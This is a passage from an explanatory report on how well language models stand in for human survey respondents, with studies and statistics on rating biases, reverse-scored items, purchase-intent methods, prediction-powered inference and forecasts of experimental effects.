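| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 33% | 41% | 74% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 58% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 25% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 62% | 8% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 102% |

(The sums are calculated before rounding.)

Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model had rejected the claim in a neutral question. By this measure, four of the five models answered "yes" too often, as people do, and GPT-4o hardly leaned either way. The comparison works for "Do you agree?", but a "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the claim, so the measure mixes two opposite answers. The neutral question also always listed acceptance first, which may have made it more common. The test used old models and one wording per condition, but its main practical point holds, because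 a small change in wording altered many answers.

### Questionnaires that measure one trait with several statements

Psychologists often measure a trait with a series of statements, some of them negative. A questionnaire on attitudes to change might include both "I enjoy new ideas" and "I usually resist new ideas". Unlike in the ESS example, the numbers mean the same for both statements, but agreement with the second indicates a less positive attitude. Before adding up each person's answers, researchers therefore reverse their answers to the negative statements. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reversed answer is 6 minus the original one.

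Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, extended their earlier test on Lithuanian employees, in which 13 of the 68 statements were negative in this sense. The human answers to these statements were already reversed, but in the earlier test the researchers forgot to reverse the models' answers. On resisting new ideas, GPT-5.4-mini's average of 1.97 was close to the human average of 1.86, but the first version compared it with the reversed human average of 4.14. Correcting the mistake raised the scores of all 36 rescored models and moved GPT-5.4-mini from first place to tenth. A scale error can therefore come from the researchers' analysis, even when the model's answers fit the question.

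The new test covered 47 ordinary language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale and produce no text. All of them distinguished positive from negative statements less sharply than people did. People's average answer was 2.0 points higher on positive statements than on negative ones, while the median ordinary model's was 1.2 points higher. Microsoft-Decision-1 had the smallest difference, 0.2 points, and its average answer on resisting new ideas was 3.86, which would fit a positive statement.

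A small difference between a model's answers to positive and negative statements can result from answering near the middle of the scale, rather than from misreading the negative statements or tending to agree with everything. The median ordinary model's answers were close to the middle on both kinds of statement. They were lower than people's on positive statements and higher on negative ones, by similar amounts. Only 3% of its answers were at either end of the scale, compared with 27% of people's, and 38% were at the midpoint, compared with 21%. Several decision models, however, were about right on positive statements, so their problem was specific to negative ones.

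The ordinary models' answers also fitted together too neatly. The average correlation between two statements was 0.36 for the median model and 0.22 for people. Researchers judge the reliability of a questionnaire partly by such correlations. For k statements with an average correlation r between them, a common measure is

Cronbach's α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With five statements, raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 raises α from 0.68 to 0.83. Synthetic answers can therefore make a mediocre questionnaire look reliable. In this test, the median α was 0.88 for the typical ordinary model and 0.81 for people.

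One possible cause is that the ordinary models answered all 68 statements in one text, so each answer could influence the next. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answers can steer its later ones, and that how strongly they do so depends on the model, its version and its instructions. Decision models gave largely independent answers, and most of these models came closer to the human level of correlation. But they were worse at reproducing which statements belong together, because their answers to nearly all the statements rose or fell together.

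Researchers can turn a decision model's probabilities into single answers by choosing each answer at random according to those probabilities. This made the overall distribution of answers more realistic for all 14 models, but it weakened the match with the pattern of correlations in human answers, because each random choice was independent of the others.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's comparison of successive releases in ten product lines provides no evidence that newer models answer a questionnaire more like a person does. On a combined score for similarity to the human data, the newest release scored lower in eight lines, and in five of these the drop was larger than chance would explain. The largest drops were large mostly because of one very noisy part of the score. The ranking of the top models is also unreliable, because a second sample of 100 real people scored below the best models.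 All the models ran with minimal reasoning.

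## Ratings of consumer products

Before launching a new toothpaste or shower gel, a company often describes the idea to a few hundred people and asks how likely they are to buy it. Language models can answer the same question in seconds, but the first comparisons with people's answers were discouraging.

*Using large language models to generate silicon samples* (Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 articles containing 285 comparisons between human and synthetic samples, across 96 tasks in seven fields, not just consumer research. *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM* (Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the results were similar in 24.9% of these comparisons, partly similar in 9.8% and different in 65.3%. Models reproduced findings about personality and political preferences, but they often failed to reproduce well-known consumer behavior, such as the sunk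 cost fallacy (continuing with something because one has already paid for it).

The 2024 review covers GPT-4 and older models. Its tally does not estimate the chance that a new synthetic survey will fail, because each article contributed about ten comparisons on average, and comparisons from the same article often share a model and a prompt.

### Why direct ratings cluster at 3

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result. It used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans each rated one idea for a personal care product from 1 (would definitely not buy) to 5 (would definitely buy). All nine researchers work for either Colgate-Palmolive, which could save money on surveys if the method works, or PyMC Labs, a consultancy that could gain clients from it.

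GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both several generations old by December 2026, answered as personas with the participants' age, gender, location and, where available, income and ethnicity. When GPT-4o had to reply with a single number, it gave an average rating of 2.96, while people averaged 4.0. The models usually answered 3, sometimes 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5.

As in the omnibus survey, the models may have given nearly every persona the most likely answer. This can explain why the ratings cluster on one number, but not why that number is 3, since most people answered 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues describe 3 as a "safe" choice. A model with little information about whether a persona would like a product can avoid a large error in either direction by choosing the midpoint. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Prompts that encouraged higher ratings made the distributions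 somewhat more realistic but the ranking of products less accurate.

Newer models can have the same tendency. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and a Mistral model favored middle answers on European survey questions.

Ratings can also cluster elsewhere on the scale. In *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate soft drink brands from 1 to 7 in the role of 461 US consumers. The ratings again varied too little, but they were too high, especially for well-known brands. On average, they were 1.2 points away from people's ratings.

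### Turning a written reaction into a rating

Maier and colleagues avoided asking for a number. Their method, semantic similarity rating, works as follows:

1. The model receives a persona and a description of the product, and writes a brief reply about how likely it is to buy it.
2. An embedding model converts the reply and five reference statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The statements range from one like "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" for a rating of 1 to "It's very likely that I'd buy it" for a 5.
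3. A formula called cosine similarity measures how close the reply is to each statement.
4. The researchers subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divide each result by the total:

share of a rating = (its similarity − lowest similarity) / sum of these differences.

Here is an example with invented similarities for the reply "I'd probably buy it if it isn't too expensive":

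| Rating | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 25% |

The average rating is 3.8. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 19% and 21%, and the average would be 3.0 for almost any reply. The raw similarities are close because all five statements are about buying a product, even when they express opposite intentions.

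The researchers repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements, then averaged the results over two replies per persona and over all the personas in a survey.

This procedure spreads even a single reply over several ratings. If 300 synthetic consumers all wrote the sentence in the example, the survey would show 10% choosing 2, 25% choosing 3, 40% choosing 4 and 25% choosing 5, which could look like a human result. A realistic distribution therefore doesn't prove that synthetic consumers differ from one another as people do.

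Kaiser and colleagues also tried the method on soft drinks, but they kept only the closest rating for each reply, so all the variation came from differences between replies. These ratings varied more than the direct ones but less than people's, and they were still too high.

The wording of the reference statements also affects accuracy. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tested how often a similar method gave short texts the correct rating. Statements in everyday language produced exact matches 29 percentage points more often than statements in formal survey language. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 90% across eight subjects. The tests were small, with 17 texts in the first round and 69 in the second.

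The method can go wrong because similarity in meaning doesn't always follow the order of the scale. One of those texts, a "maybe" that should get a 3, was closest to the statement for 3, but the statement for 1 came next, ahead of those for 2 and 4.

Maier and colleagues adjusted their reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys they report results on. They acknowledge that the statements might not work as well on other surveys.

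### What "90% of human reliability" measures

The main claim is that synthetic consumers achieved 90% of human test–retest reliability. No participant took a survey twice. Instead, the researchers split the participants in each survey randomly into two halves and calculated each half's average rating. The correlation between the halves across the 57 products shows how well one human sample predicts another. They also correlated the averages of one human half with those of an equally large synthetic sample, and repeated all this 2,000 times. Their score, called correlation attainment, is

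average correlation between people and model / average correlation between two human halves.

A score of 90% therefore does not mean the model predicted 90% of answers correctly. For GPT-4o, the correlation between synthetic and human averages was 0.72, so the synthetic averages account for about half of the variation in human averages between products.

The score can also exceed 100%, because both human halves contain random error, while a model that predicted the public's true average for every product would have none. As with digital twins, the limit on the model's correlation is the square root of the correlation between the halves. If the halves correlate at 0.80, for example, the limit is √0.80 = 0.89, which is a score of 112%. A score of 90% would then be about 80% of the maximum. The score is best understood as a comparison with a second survey of 75 to 200 people, the size of the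 human halves.

Correlation attainment measures only how well the differences between product averages match. It doesn't test whether a synthetic consumer gives the same rating as the person it copies, or whether anybody would buy the product, since the human answers are only stated intentions. It is also unaffected by the overall level of the ratings, so GPT-4o's direct ratings still scored 82% even though they were a full point too low on average.

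A second measure compares the distributions:

similarity = 1 − largest gap between the cumulative shares.

If every synthetic consumer answers 3 and 74% of people answer 4 or 5, the two samples differ by 74 points in the share answering 3 or less. The similarity is then 0.26, the same as GPT-4o's actual average for direct ratings.

### Results with and without demographics

The table shows correlation attainment first and similarity of distributions second. The written replies use the average of all six sets of reference statements.

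| Model and form of the product description | Direct rating, with demographics | Written reply, with demographics | Written reply, without demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | 81.7% / 0.26 | 90.2% / 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o, text | 89.6% / 0.36 | 82.5% / 0.84 | 47.4% / 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | 80.2% / 0.39 | 90.6% / 0.80 | 15.5% / 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text | 67.5% / 0.45 | 73.0% / 0.80 | 57.4% / 0.91 |

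Written replies produced much more realistic distributions than direct ratings in every case. Their effect on ranking was less consistent. When GPT-4o received the product description as text, direct ratings ranked the products better.

Some of the improvement in the distributions comes from having the model write a reply before rating, rather than from the conversion. When GPT-4o read its own replies to the image version and turned each one into a single number, the similarity was 0.72, compared with 0.26 for direct ratings. But the prompt for this step included examples of which remarks should get which rating, and without those examples the distributions were too narrow.

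Leaving out the demographics made the distributions more realistic and the ranking worse in all three comparisons. Both can happen because people liked nearly all the products about equally. The human averages were close to 4.0, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points between products, so a model can match most of the distributions by rating every product mildly positively. Without demographics, Gemini's averages for the image version varied by only 0.08 points between products. Maier and colleagues give an attainment of 50% in their discussion of this experiment, but that figure comes from the best of the six sets of reference statements. Averaging over all six sets gives 15.5%.

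They conclude that without a detailed persona, a model uses the product description too little. Demographics could help because a persona with money problems has a reason to reject an expensive product. But the replies without demographics still contained useful information, much of which was lost in the conversion with reference statements, since attainment was 64.3% when Gemini rated its own replies.

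Demographics may also have improved the ranking for a reason unrelated to the products. Each survey had different participants, so the personas differed between surveys too. If one survey included more people with money problems, the model could predict a lower average without using the product description. Swapping the personas between surveys would show how much this contributed.

The synthetic consumers reproduced some of the human differences by age and income, but did less well on gender and region, which had little effect on people's ratings. When given demographic details, they rated products further apart than people did. The average product ratings from GPT-4o's written replies had a standard deviation of 0.31 points for the image version and 0.42 for the text version. Maier and colleagues see the wider spread as an advantage because people tend to be too polite about weak ideas,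 but only sales data could show which ratings were more accurate.

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with LightGBM, a conventional machine learning method, which they trained on half of the surveys and tested on the other half. LightGBM reached an attainment of 65% and a similarity of 0.80, compared with 88% and 0.88 for GPT-4o. However, LightGBM received only five demographic traits and the product's category, price tier and source. The comparison therefore shows that product descriptions contain useful information, but not that a language model uses the same information better.

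### Reasons that repeat the advertisement

Maier and colleagues consider the models' written replies useful in themselves because they explain a product's strengths and weaknesses in more detail than people do. But these detailed reasons can be wrong. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) compared simulated reasons with those of 94 Indian women who had rated three sunscreens. The models often repeated selling points from the product description, even when the woman had rejected them. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her, while a simulated reason might count them in the product's favor.

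Pandey and Jajoo tested whether the reasons were informative by using them to predict purchase ratings on a five-point scale in 30 cases. The average error was 1.76 points with no reasons, 1.28 with the women's own reasons and 2.28 with reasons simulated by an OpenAI model. The test was small, was run by a company and used cases selected for their difficulty, but it suggests that simulated reasons can make a prediction worse.

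### The coffee survey

In September 2025, Verasight asked 1,519 US adults about coffee, and Morris and Leff had GPT-5 answer as the same people by choosing from the listed options. Verasight's commercial interest runs opposite to that of PyMC Labs. These are some of the results with ordinary demographic and political personas:

| | People | GPT-5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Starbucks | 91% | 100% | 9 |
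| Had heard of Dunkin' | 87% | 100% | 13 |
| Never drink coffee | 17% | 0% | 17 |
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% | 35 |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% | 45 |

GPT-5 also overestimated awareness of Peet's, a smaller chain, by 25.5 points.

Most of these errors could again come from giving each persona the most likely answer. The Dunkin' error is different because fewer than half of people had bought coffee there. GPT-5 probably overestimated how many customers a famous brand has.

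People also chose their favorite among six invented autumn drinks. Four of the drinks were each chosen by between 18% and 21% of people, while 66% of synthetic respondents chose a spiced pumpkin latte called Autumn Ember.

In a second test, the personas left out politics but included the person's coffee habits: how often they drank coffee, drip coffee and lattes, how often they went to coffee shops, what they spent each week and whether they had recently had Starbucks coffee. The mean absolute error fell from 20 to 9 points on a question comparing Starbucks' prices with those of other chains, and from 18 to 11 on the autumn drinks.

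The remaining errors were large. No synthetic respondent said Starbucks' prices were "about the same" as its competitors', and the share answering "somewhat higher" was 29 points too high. Here GPT-5 never gave the middle answer, perhaps because so much writing about Starbucks mentions its prices.

Morris and Leff also compared Net Promoter Scores, a common measure of customer loyalty. People rate how likely they are to recommend a brand from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or less. Even with the added habits, the synthetic scores for four brands were all too low, by an average of 18 points. A model that avoids the top of the scale would produce this error, because an answer of 8 instead of 9 doesn't count toward the first percentage.

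### Why the two tests reached different verdicts

The measures differ so much that the same answers could do well on one test and very badly on the other. GPT-4o's direct ratings of personal care products scored 82% for ranking the products but had an average gap of 74 points in cumulative shares. The total variation distance must therefore be at least 0.74, and with five options the mean absolute error must be at least 2/5 × 74, or about 30 points, which is worse than the coffee survey's average of 19.8 points.

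The tasks also differed. In the personal care test, the prompt described the product in full, and the model had to judge how appealing it was. A product description gives no information about whether a person drinks coffee every day or has heard of Peet's. The autumn drinks are the closest match, but people had to choose among them instead of rating each one. If every persona liked Autumn Ember slightly more than the other drinks, its average rating would be only slightly higher, but every persona would choose it.

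Maier and colleagues think their method worked partly because people write so much online about products such as toothpaste. But people also write a lot about coffee, so the amount of text alone can't explain the difference. Asking GPT-5 for a written reaction to each autumn drink and converting it into a rating would show how much of the error came from the form of the question.

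## What uneven accuracy means for replacing respondents

Morris and Leff could measure GPT-5's errors on coffee questions because 1,519 people had answered the same questions. A company that uses synthetic respondents instead of a survey has no human answers to compare. It can only judge the model by its average error on other questions, which is a poor predictor of the error on a new question because errors vary so much between questions.

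Verasight's THESEUS agents, for example, were off by an average of 6.6 points on 16 political questions, and their second-largest error was 11.0 points. If a new question came from the same pool, its error would be equally likely to take any of the 17 places in a ranking with the other 16, so the chance that it would be smaller than 11.0 points is 15/17, or 88%. This estimate holds only if the new question resembles the old ones, and companies often commission a survey because nobody has asked the question before.

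Checking the model's prediction on the new question itself requires the human answers that the model was supposed to replace. A survey of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to tell a good prediction from a mediocre one. A company could narrow the margin to about 3 points by surveying 1,000 people, but then it would no longer need the model's prediction.

### Estimating the error in advance

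*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* describes the same problem for a company with a fixed budget. A model may distinguish well between people who would and wouldn't pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte, yet give uniform or misleading answers about banning gas stoves. Before the survey, the company has only the questions, the answer options and the model's predictions, so it can't tell which questions the model predicts well.

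A model could also estimate its own error. The best evidence that this can work comes from economics experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had six models forecast the results of experiments from the study plans and give a range for each result that should contain it 80% of the time. The ranges contained 75 to 83% of the results for five of the models, and 65% for GPT-5.1, the oldest. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a range's width could give some warning that a result was hard to predict.

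These forecasts were of differences between groups in an experiment, not of the share of the public that holds an opinion. Ranges that contain the true value 80% of the time overall could contain it 95% of the time on easy subjects and 50% on hard ones. In a similar test for surveys, the model would give a range around each percentage, and researchers would compare it with polls published after the model's training cut-off.

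Cheaper checks can identify some predictions that must be wrong. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) had models rate how much various claims could harm particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If the men's ratings average 2 and the women's average 4, the average person's rating cannot be 5. Only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt met the standard of placing the average person between the two groups on at least 80% of claims. The test is hard to pass when a model gives men and women nearly the same ratings, because a tiny random difference can push the average person's rating outside the range between them.

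Their second check tests whether the answers match what experts expect, which is that men and women agree about claims such as "a circle is round" and differ on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. GPT-4's ratings for men and women differed by only 0.07 points on abortion, while those from an early version of GPT-3.5 differed by 3.4 points on abortion but also by 0.45 on the obvious claims. Failing such a check is a good reason to reject a model, but passing it is weak evidence of accuracy, since the average person's rating can fall between those for men and women even when all three are wrong.

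### What a synthetic margin of error measures

Pollsters usually calculate the margin of error for a percentage as

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The formula describes how much the result would vary if the pollster drew another random sample from the same population. With synthetic respondents, that population consists of the answers the model would give, so the formula measures only random error and leaves out the model's bias.

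Suppose about half the public supports a policy and the model's answers are 3 points too high on average, which would be a very good result:

| Synthetic respondents | Reported margin of error | Chance that the reported range contains the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 91% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | 52% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | under 0.01% |

The chance should be 95% in every row. Instead, it falls as the number of synthetic respondents grows.

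Tests of statistical significance have the same weakness. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) presents cheap extra responses as a way to increase statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. With n responses, the paper's formula is

power = Φ(√n × Δ/σ − 1.96),

where Δ is the effect, σ is the standard deviation of the answers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is correct for responses from one population, but the effect it detects is the model's. If an advertisement has no effect on people but shifts the model's answers by 0.05 standard deviations, 100 responses will detect the shift about 7% of the time and 10,000 will detect it more than 99% of the time. The larger study gives nearly certain evidence of an effect that exists only in the model.

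### Correcting the model with human answers

A researcher can still use a biased model by measuring its bias on a random sample of people. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The researcher asks n people a question, has the model predict their answers, and has it make predictions for a much larger group from the same population. The estimate is

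average answer of the n people + λ × (average prediction for the large group − average prediction for the n people),

where λ is the weight given to the model.

For example, suppose 42% of 1,000 people support a policy, and the model predicts 60% support among them and 58% in the large group. With λ = 1, the estimate is 42 + (58 − 60) = 40%, or the model's 58% minus the 18 points by which it overestimated support among the 1,000 people. With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the model and reports 42%.

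The model's bias cancels out because it is the same, on average, in both groups. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) explains that the resulting confidence intervals are therefore valid even when the predictions are biased. The cancellation depends on the n people being a fair sample of the larger group. If the human survey reaches too few young people and nobody corrects for it, the combined estimate also underrepresents them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a variant of the method called the mixed subjects design, in which researchers treat language models' answers as potentially informative observations alongside human subjects' answers.

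How much the model helps depends on the correlation r between its predictions and people's answers. With unlimited predictions, the variance of the estimate is

(σ² − 2λrσs + λ²s²) / n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and s that of the predictions. The best weight is λ = rσ/s, which gives a variance of σ²(1 − r²) / n. An ordinary survey of n people has a variance of σ²/n, so with the model's help

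n people are worth n / (1 − r²) people.

| Correlation r | What 1,000 people are worth | People needed to match an ordinary survey of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,042 | 960 |
| 0.40 | 1,190 | 840 |
| 0.70 | 1,961 | 510 |
| 0.90 | 5,263 | 190 |

The first row corresponds to the average correlation of 0.20 for the Columbia digital twins. The last column follows the rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that the required sample falls by a fraction of about r². In the paper's simulations, the formulas worked well except with fewer than 20 human answers.

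The weight matters most when the model is weak. If the predictions and the answers are equally spread out and r is 0.20, subtracting the model's measured error in full (λ = 1) gives a variance 60% higher than ignoring the model would. A sample of 1,000 people then gives only as much precision as 625 people would without the model.

Precision also depends on the number of predictions, though these are cheap. With n people surveyed and N predictions for the larger group, r² in the formula becomes r² × N / (N + n). At r = 0.70, surveying 1,000 people gives the same precision as surveying 1,325 without predictions if there are 1,000 predictions, and 1,803 if there are 10,000.

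A model can predict the overall percentage accurately without reducing the number of interviews a survey needs. If it gives everyone the same 42% chance of supporting a policy, it saves no interviews even if 42% is exactly right, because the predictions contain no information about which people support the policy. The saving is smallest on questions where the model is worst at predicting how people's answers differ, and those are often the questions where researchers most want help.

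In practice, the gains from language models have been small. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) tested the method on the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey, a large US government survey. For estimating averages, the best language model helped as much as adding 2.8% more respondents to the first survey and 2.6% more to the second. By the formula above, these gains correspond to a correlation of only about 0.16. A statistical model trained on past data helped as much as adding 12.2% more respondents to the health survey, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33.

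Slides from the National Academies report a larger gain for data on what people eat. Adding 10,000 language model responses to 100 human ones improved precision by about 15%, the same gain as adding 15 more people.

If past human answers to similar questions exist, a conventional method will often predict answers better than a language model. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), all four conventional methods predicted individuals' answers better than the four language models did.

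A company could also collect more human answers on the questions where the model is weak. To minimize the total variance, it should make the number of answers to each question proportional to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the human answers and r is their correlation with the model's predictions. If two questions have equal spreads and correlations of 0.70 and 0.20, the company should collect 422 of every 1,000 answers on the first and 578 on the second. But this lowers the total variance by only 2.4% compared with an equal split, and the company would have to know both correlations before the survey.

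No standard number of human answers makes a synthetic panel safe. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists many factors that affect how many are needed, including the response rate, how much the answers vary and which subgroup the researcher wants to study. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) apply the same idea to experiments. They consider silicon sampling unreliable as a replacement for people and provide software that helps researchers choose an estimator and divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

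### Predicting the effects of experiments

Uneven errors are tolerable in some uses of synthetic respondents because people still give the final answer. For example, a researcher with ten drafts of a message can have a model rank them and then test the best three on people, which will show if the model's first choice was a bad one. A bias that raises all ten ratings equally doesn't change the ranking. If the drafts' true effects follow a normal distribution and correlate with the predictions at 0.5, the model's first choice will on average be about 0.77 standard deviations better than a draft picked at random.

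In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and measure the treatment effect as the difference between the groups' average answers. If a model's average answers are 10 points too high in both groups, the difference is still right. Models could therefore predict treatment effects well even where they predict opinions badly.

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. It collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants, chosen to represent the US population, and had GPT-4 simulate how such people would respond. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 actual effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published at GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory cannot explain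 the result. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) gives the correlation in the study's 2024 working paper as 0.85.

However, GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A researcher could correct for this by halving the predictions. A study planned with the uncorrected predictions would have only a quarter of the participants it needs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If the study were designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, its actual chance would be about 29%.

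GPT-4 was also less accurate on 15 megastudies, which compare many ways of influencing the same outcome, though it still did about as well as pooled experts. Choosing among ten drafts is more like a megastudy than a collection of unrelated experiments, so the lower correlation for megastudies is the better guide to how well a model would choose. In the 2024 version, correlations were low for field experiments, which measure behavior in everyday settings, and for differences in effects between demographic groups. So a company that wants to know which message works best on women has little reason to trust the predictions. The finding that models often pick the wrong target group supports this.

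*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports a better result for field experiments. Its system predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy, though the models may have learned some of these published results in training. The system did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

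Vivalt's test, the source of the 80% ranges, addresses the problem of memory and uses much newer models. The models read each study's plan and forecast the effect directly, without simulating any respondents. The main sample contains 1,459 effects from 36 papers, all released in 2026 and after the training cut-off of the model making the forecast. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Vivalt tested on papers released since May, the results were:

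| Forecast | Median error (standard deviations) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| No effect | – | 0.040 |

Most of the effects are small, so even a small median error matters. Taking square roots of the last column gives a typical error of about 0.15 standard deviations for GPT-6 Astra and a typical effect of 0.20. Some of that error is random noise in the experiments. Where Vivalt could remove the noise, the typical error was 0.12 and the typical effect was 0.20. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts therefore contain a good deal of information about the results, but they are far from a substitute for running the experiments.

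The studies may also have been easier to predict than most, because Vivalt needed detailed plans and the forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans. Of 14,103 questions drawn from the plans, only 5,307 matched a result in the papers, and further checks removed most of those.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė reach a similar view from their workplace questionnaire. They consider language models good enough to predict the direction of an effect in a pilot study, but advise against using them to calculate a sample size or replace a human sample.

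Language models can give realistic survey answers and still misestimate treatment effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. They used three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points per person on a 100-point scale, only slightly worse than regressions fitted to human answers, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

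Across countries, the error in the simulated answers was almost unrelated to the error in the predicted effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Showing the models answers from similar people made the simulated answers more realistic but made the predicted effects worse in eight of nine cases, so realism was a poor basis for choosing a prompt. For one outcome, the number of trees people earned by doing a tedious task, Claude's error in the predicted effect rose from 8 points to 44.

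Li and Ji trace part of the problem to the link between attitudes and behavior. Belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with people's actions, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. A model that overstates this link will predict that a persuasive message changes both belief and behavior. The study covers one subject and no large models, so the errors may be smaller for other subjects or larger models. The finding is still useful to a researcher with a new message, who can compare a model's answers with those of people who haven't seen the message but cannot check the predicted effect.

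### How analysts' choices change the result

A researcher setting up a silicon sample has to choose a model, a prompt, persona traits and a temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested 252 combinations of such choices. They included nine models, the newest being small versions of GPT-5, and personas with no demographics, age and gender only, or extensive demographics. Depending on the combination, the model answered a questionnaire's items all together, one scale at a time or one by one.

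Each combination simulated the same 85 people on two psychological scales. One measures the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other compares feelings toward African Americans and European Americans. The real people's scores on the two scales had a correlation of 0.26. In the silicon samples, the correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, so a researcher could have found a fairly strong positive link, no link or a negative one.

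The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Changing only the temperature gave these results:

| Temperature | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

With 85 respondents, some of this variation is due to chance, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.00 could be too. If all the usable combinations had the same true correlation, equal to their average of 0.21, the lowest and highest estimates would typically be around −0.1 and 0.5. The actual range was wider, so the choices did matter, but less than the extremes suggest.

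No combination was best at everything. Combinations that matched the distribution of human answers on one scale were not reliably better at matching it on the other (correlation 0.12). Accuracy at ranking people carried over somewhat better (correlation 0.40), but no combination ranked people well on either scale. A company that tunes its method on old questions therefore can't assume the same settings will work for new ones.

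Most choices of settings are defensible, so a researcher could, without intending to deceive anyone, try several and keep the one that gives the expected result. Cummins recommends registering the settings in advance and showing the results for all reasonable combinations, which would reveal how much a conclusion depends on the settings. Agreement between those results is weaker evidence that the conclusion is right, because different models share many errors, as Verasight found when it combined GPT and Claude.

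### The positions of survey organizations and vendors

Deane says the Pew Research Center surveys only real people for the sake of accuracy and out of a commitment to "people-centered" work, and Pew's test of digital twins supports that policy. Pew does use AI to write code for analyzing surveys and to sort people's written answers into categories. In those tasks a person has already given the answer, and researchers can check the model's work against it.

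NORC, the University of Chicago research organization that runs the General Social Survey, also argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research needs high-quality human data. *A Framework-Driven Approach to Responsible AI in Survey Research*, also from NORC, allows for AI, but only where it suits the purpose and with human oversight. NORC and Pew both have large panels of human respondents, so, like Verasight, they stand to benefit from their own advice. Gallup also has a panel but is experimenting with digital twins.

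Political campaigns may be especially tempted to replace respondents with language models because they often need an answer overnight. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026), a column in a magazine for campaign professionals, warns that plausible answers are more dangerous than ridiculous ones because a campaign may mistake them for evidence. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), gives more specific rules. He says campaigns should not use synthetic focus groups to find out how voters understand politics, but may use them to help make a decision, depending on how easily the decision could be reversed and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. His rules allow campaigns to use them for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding whether to form an alliance with another party.

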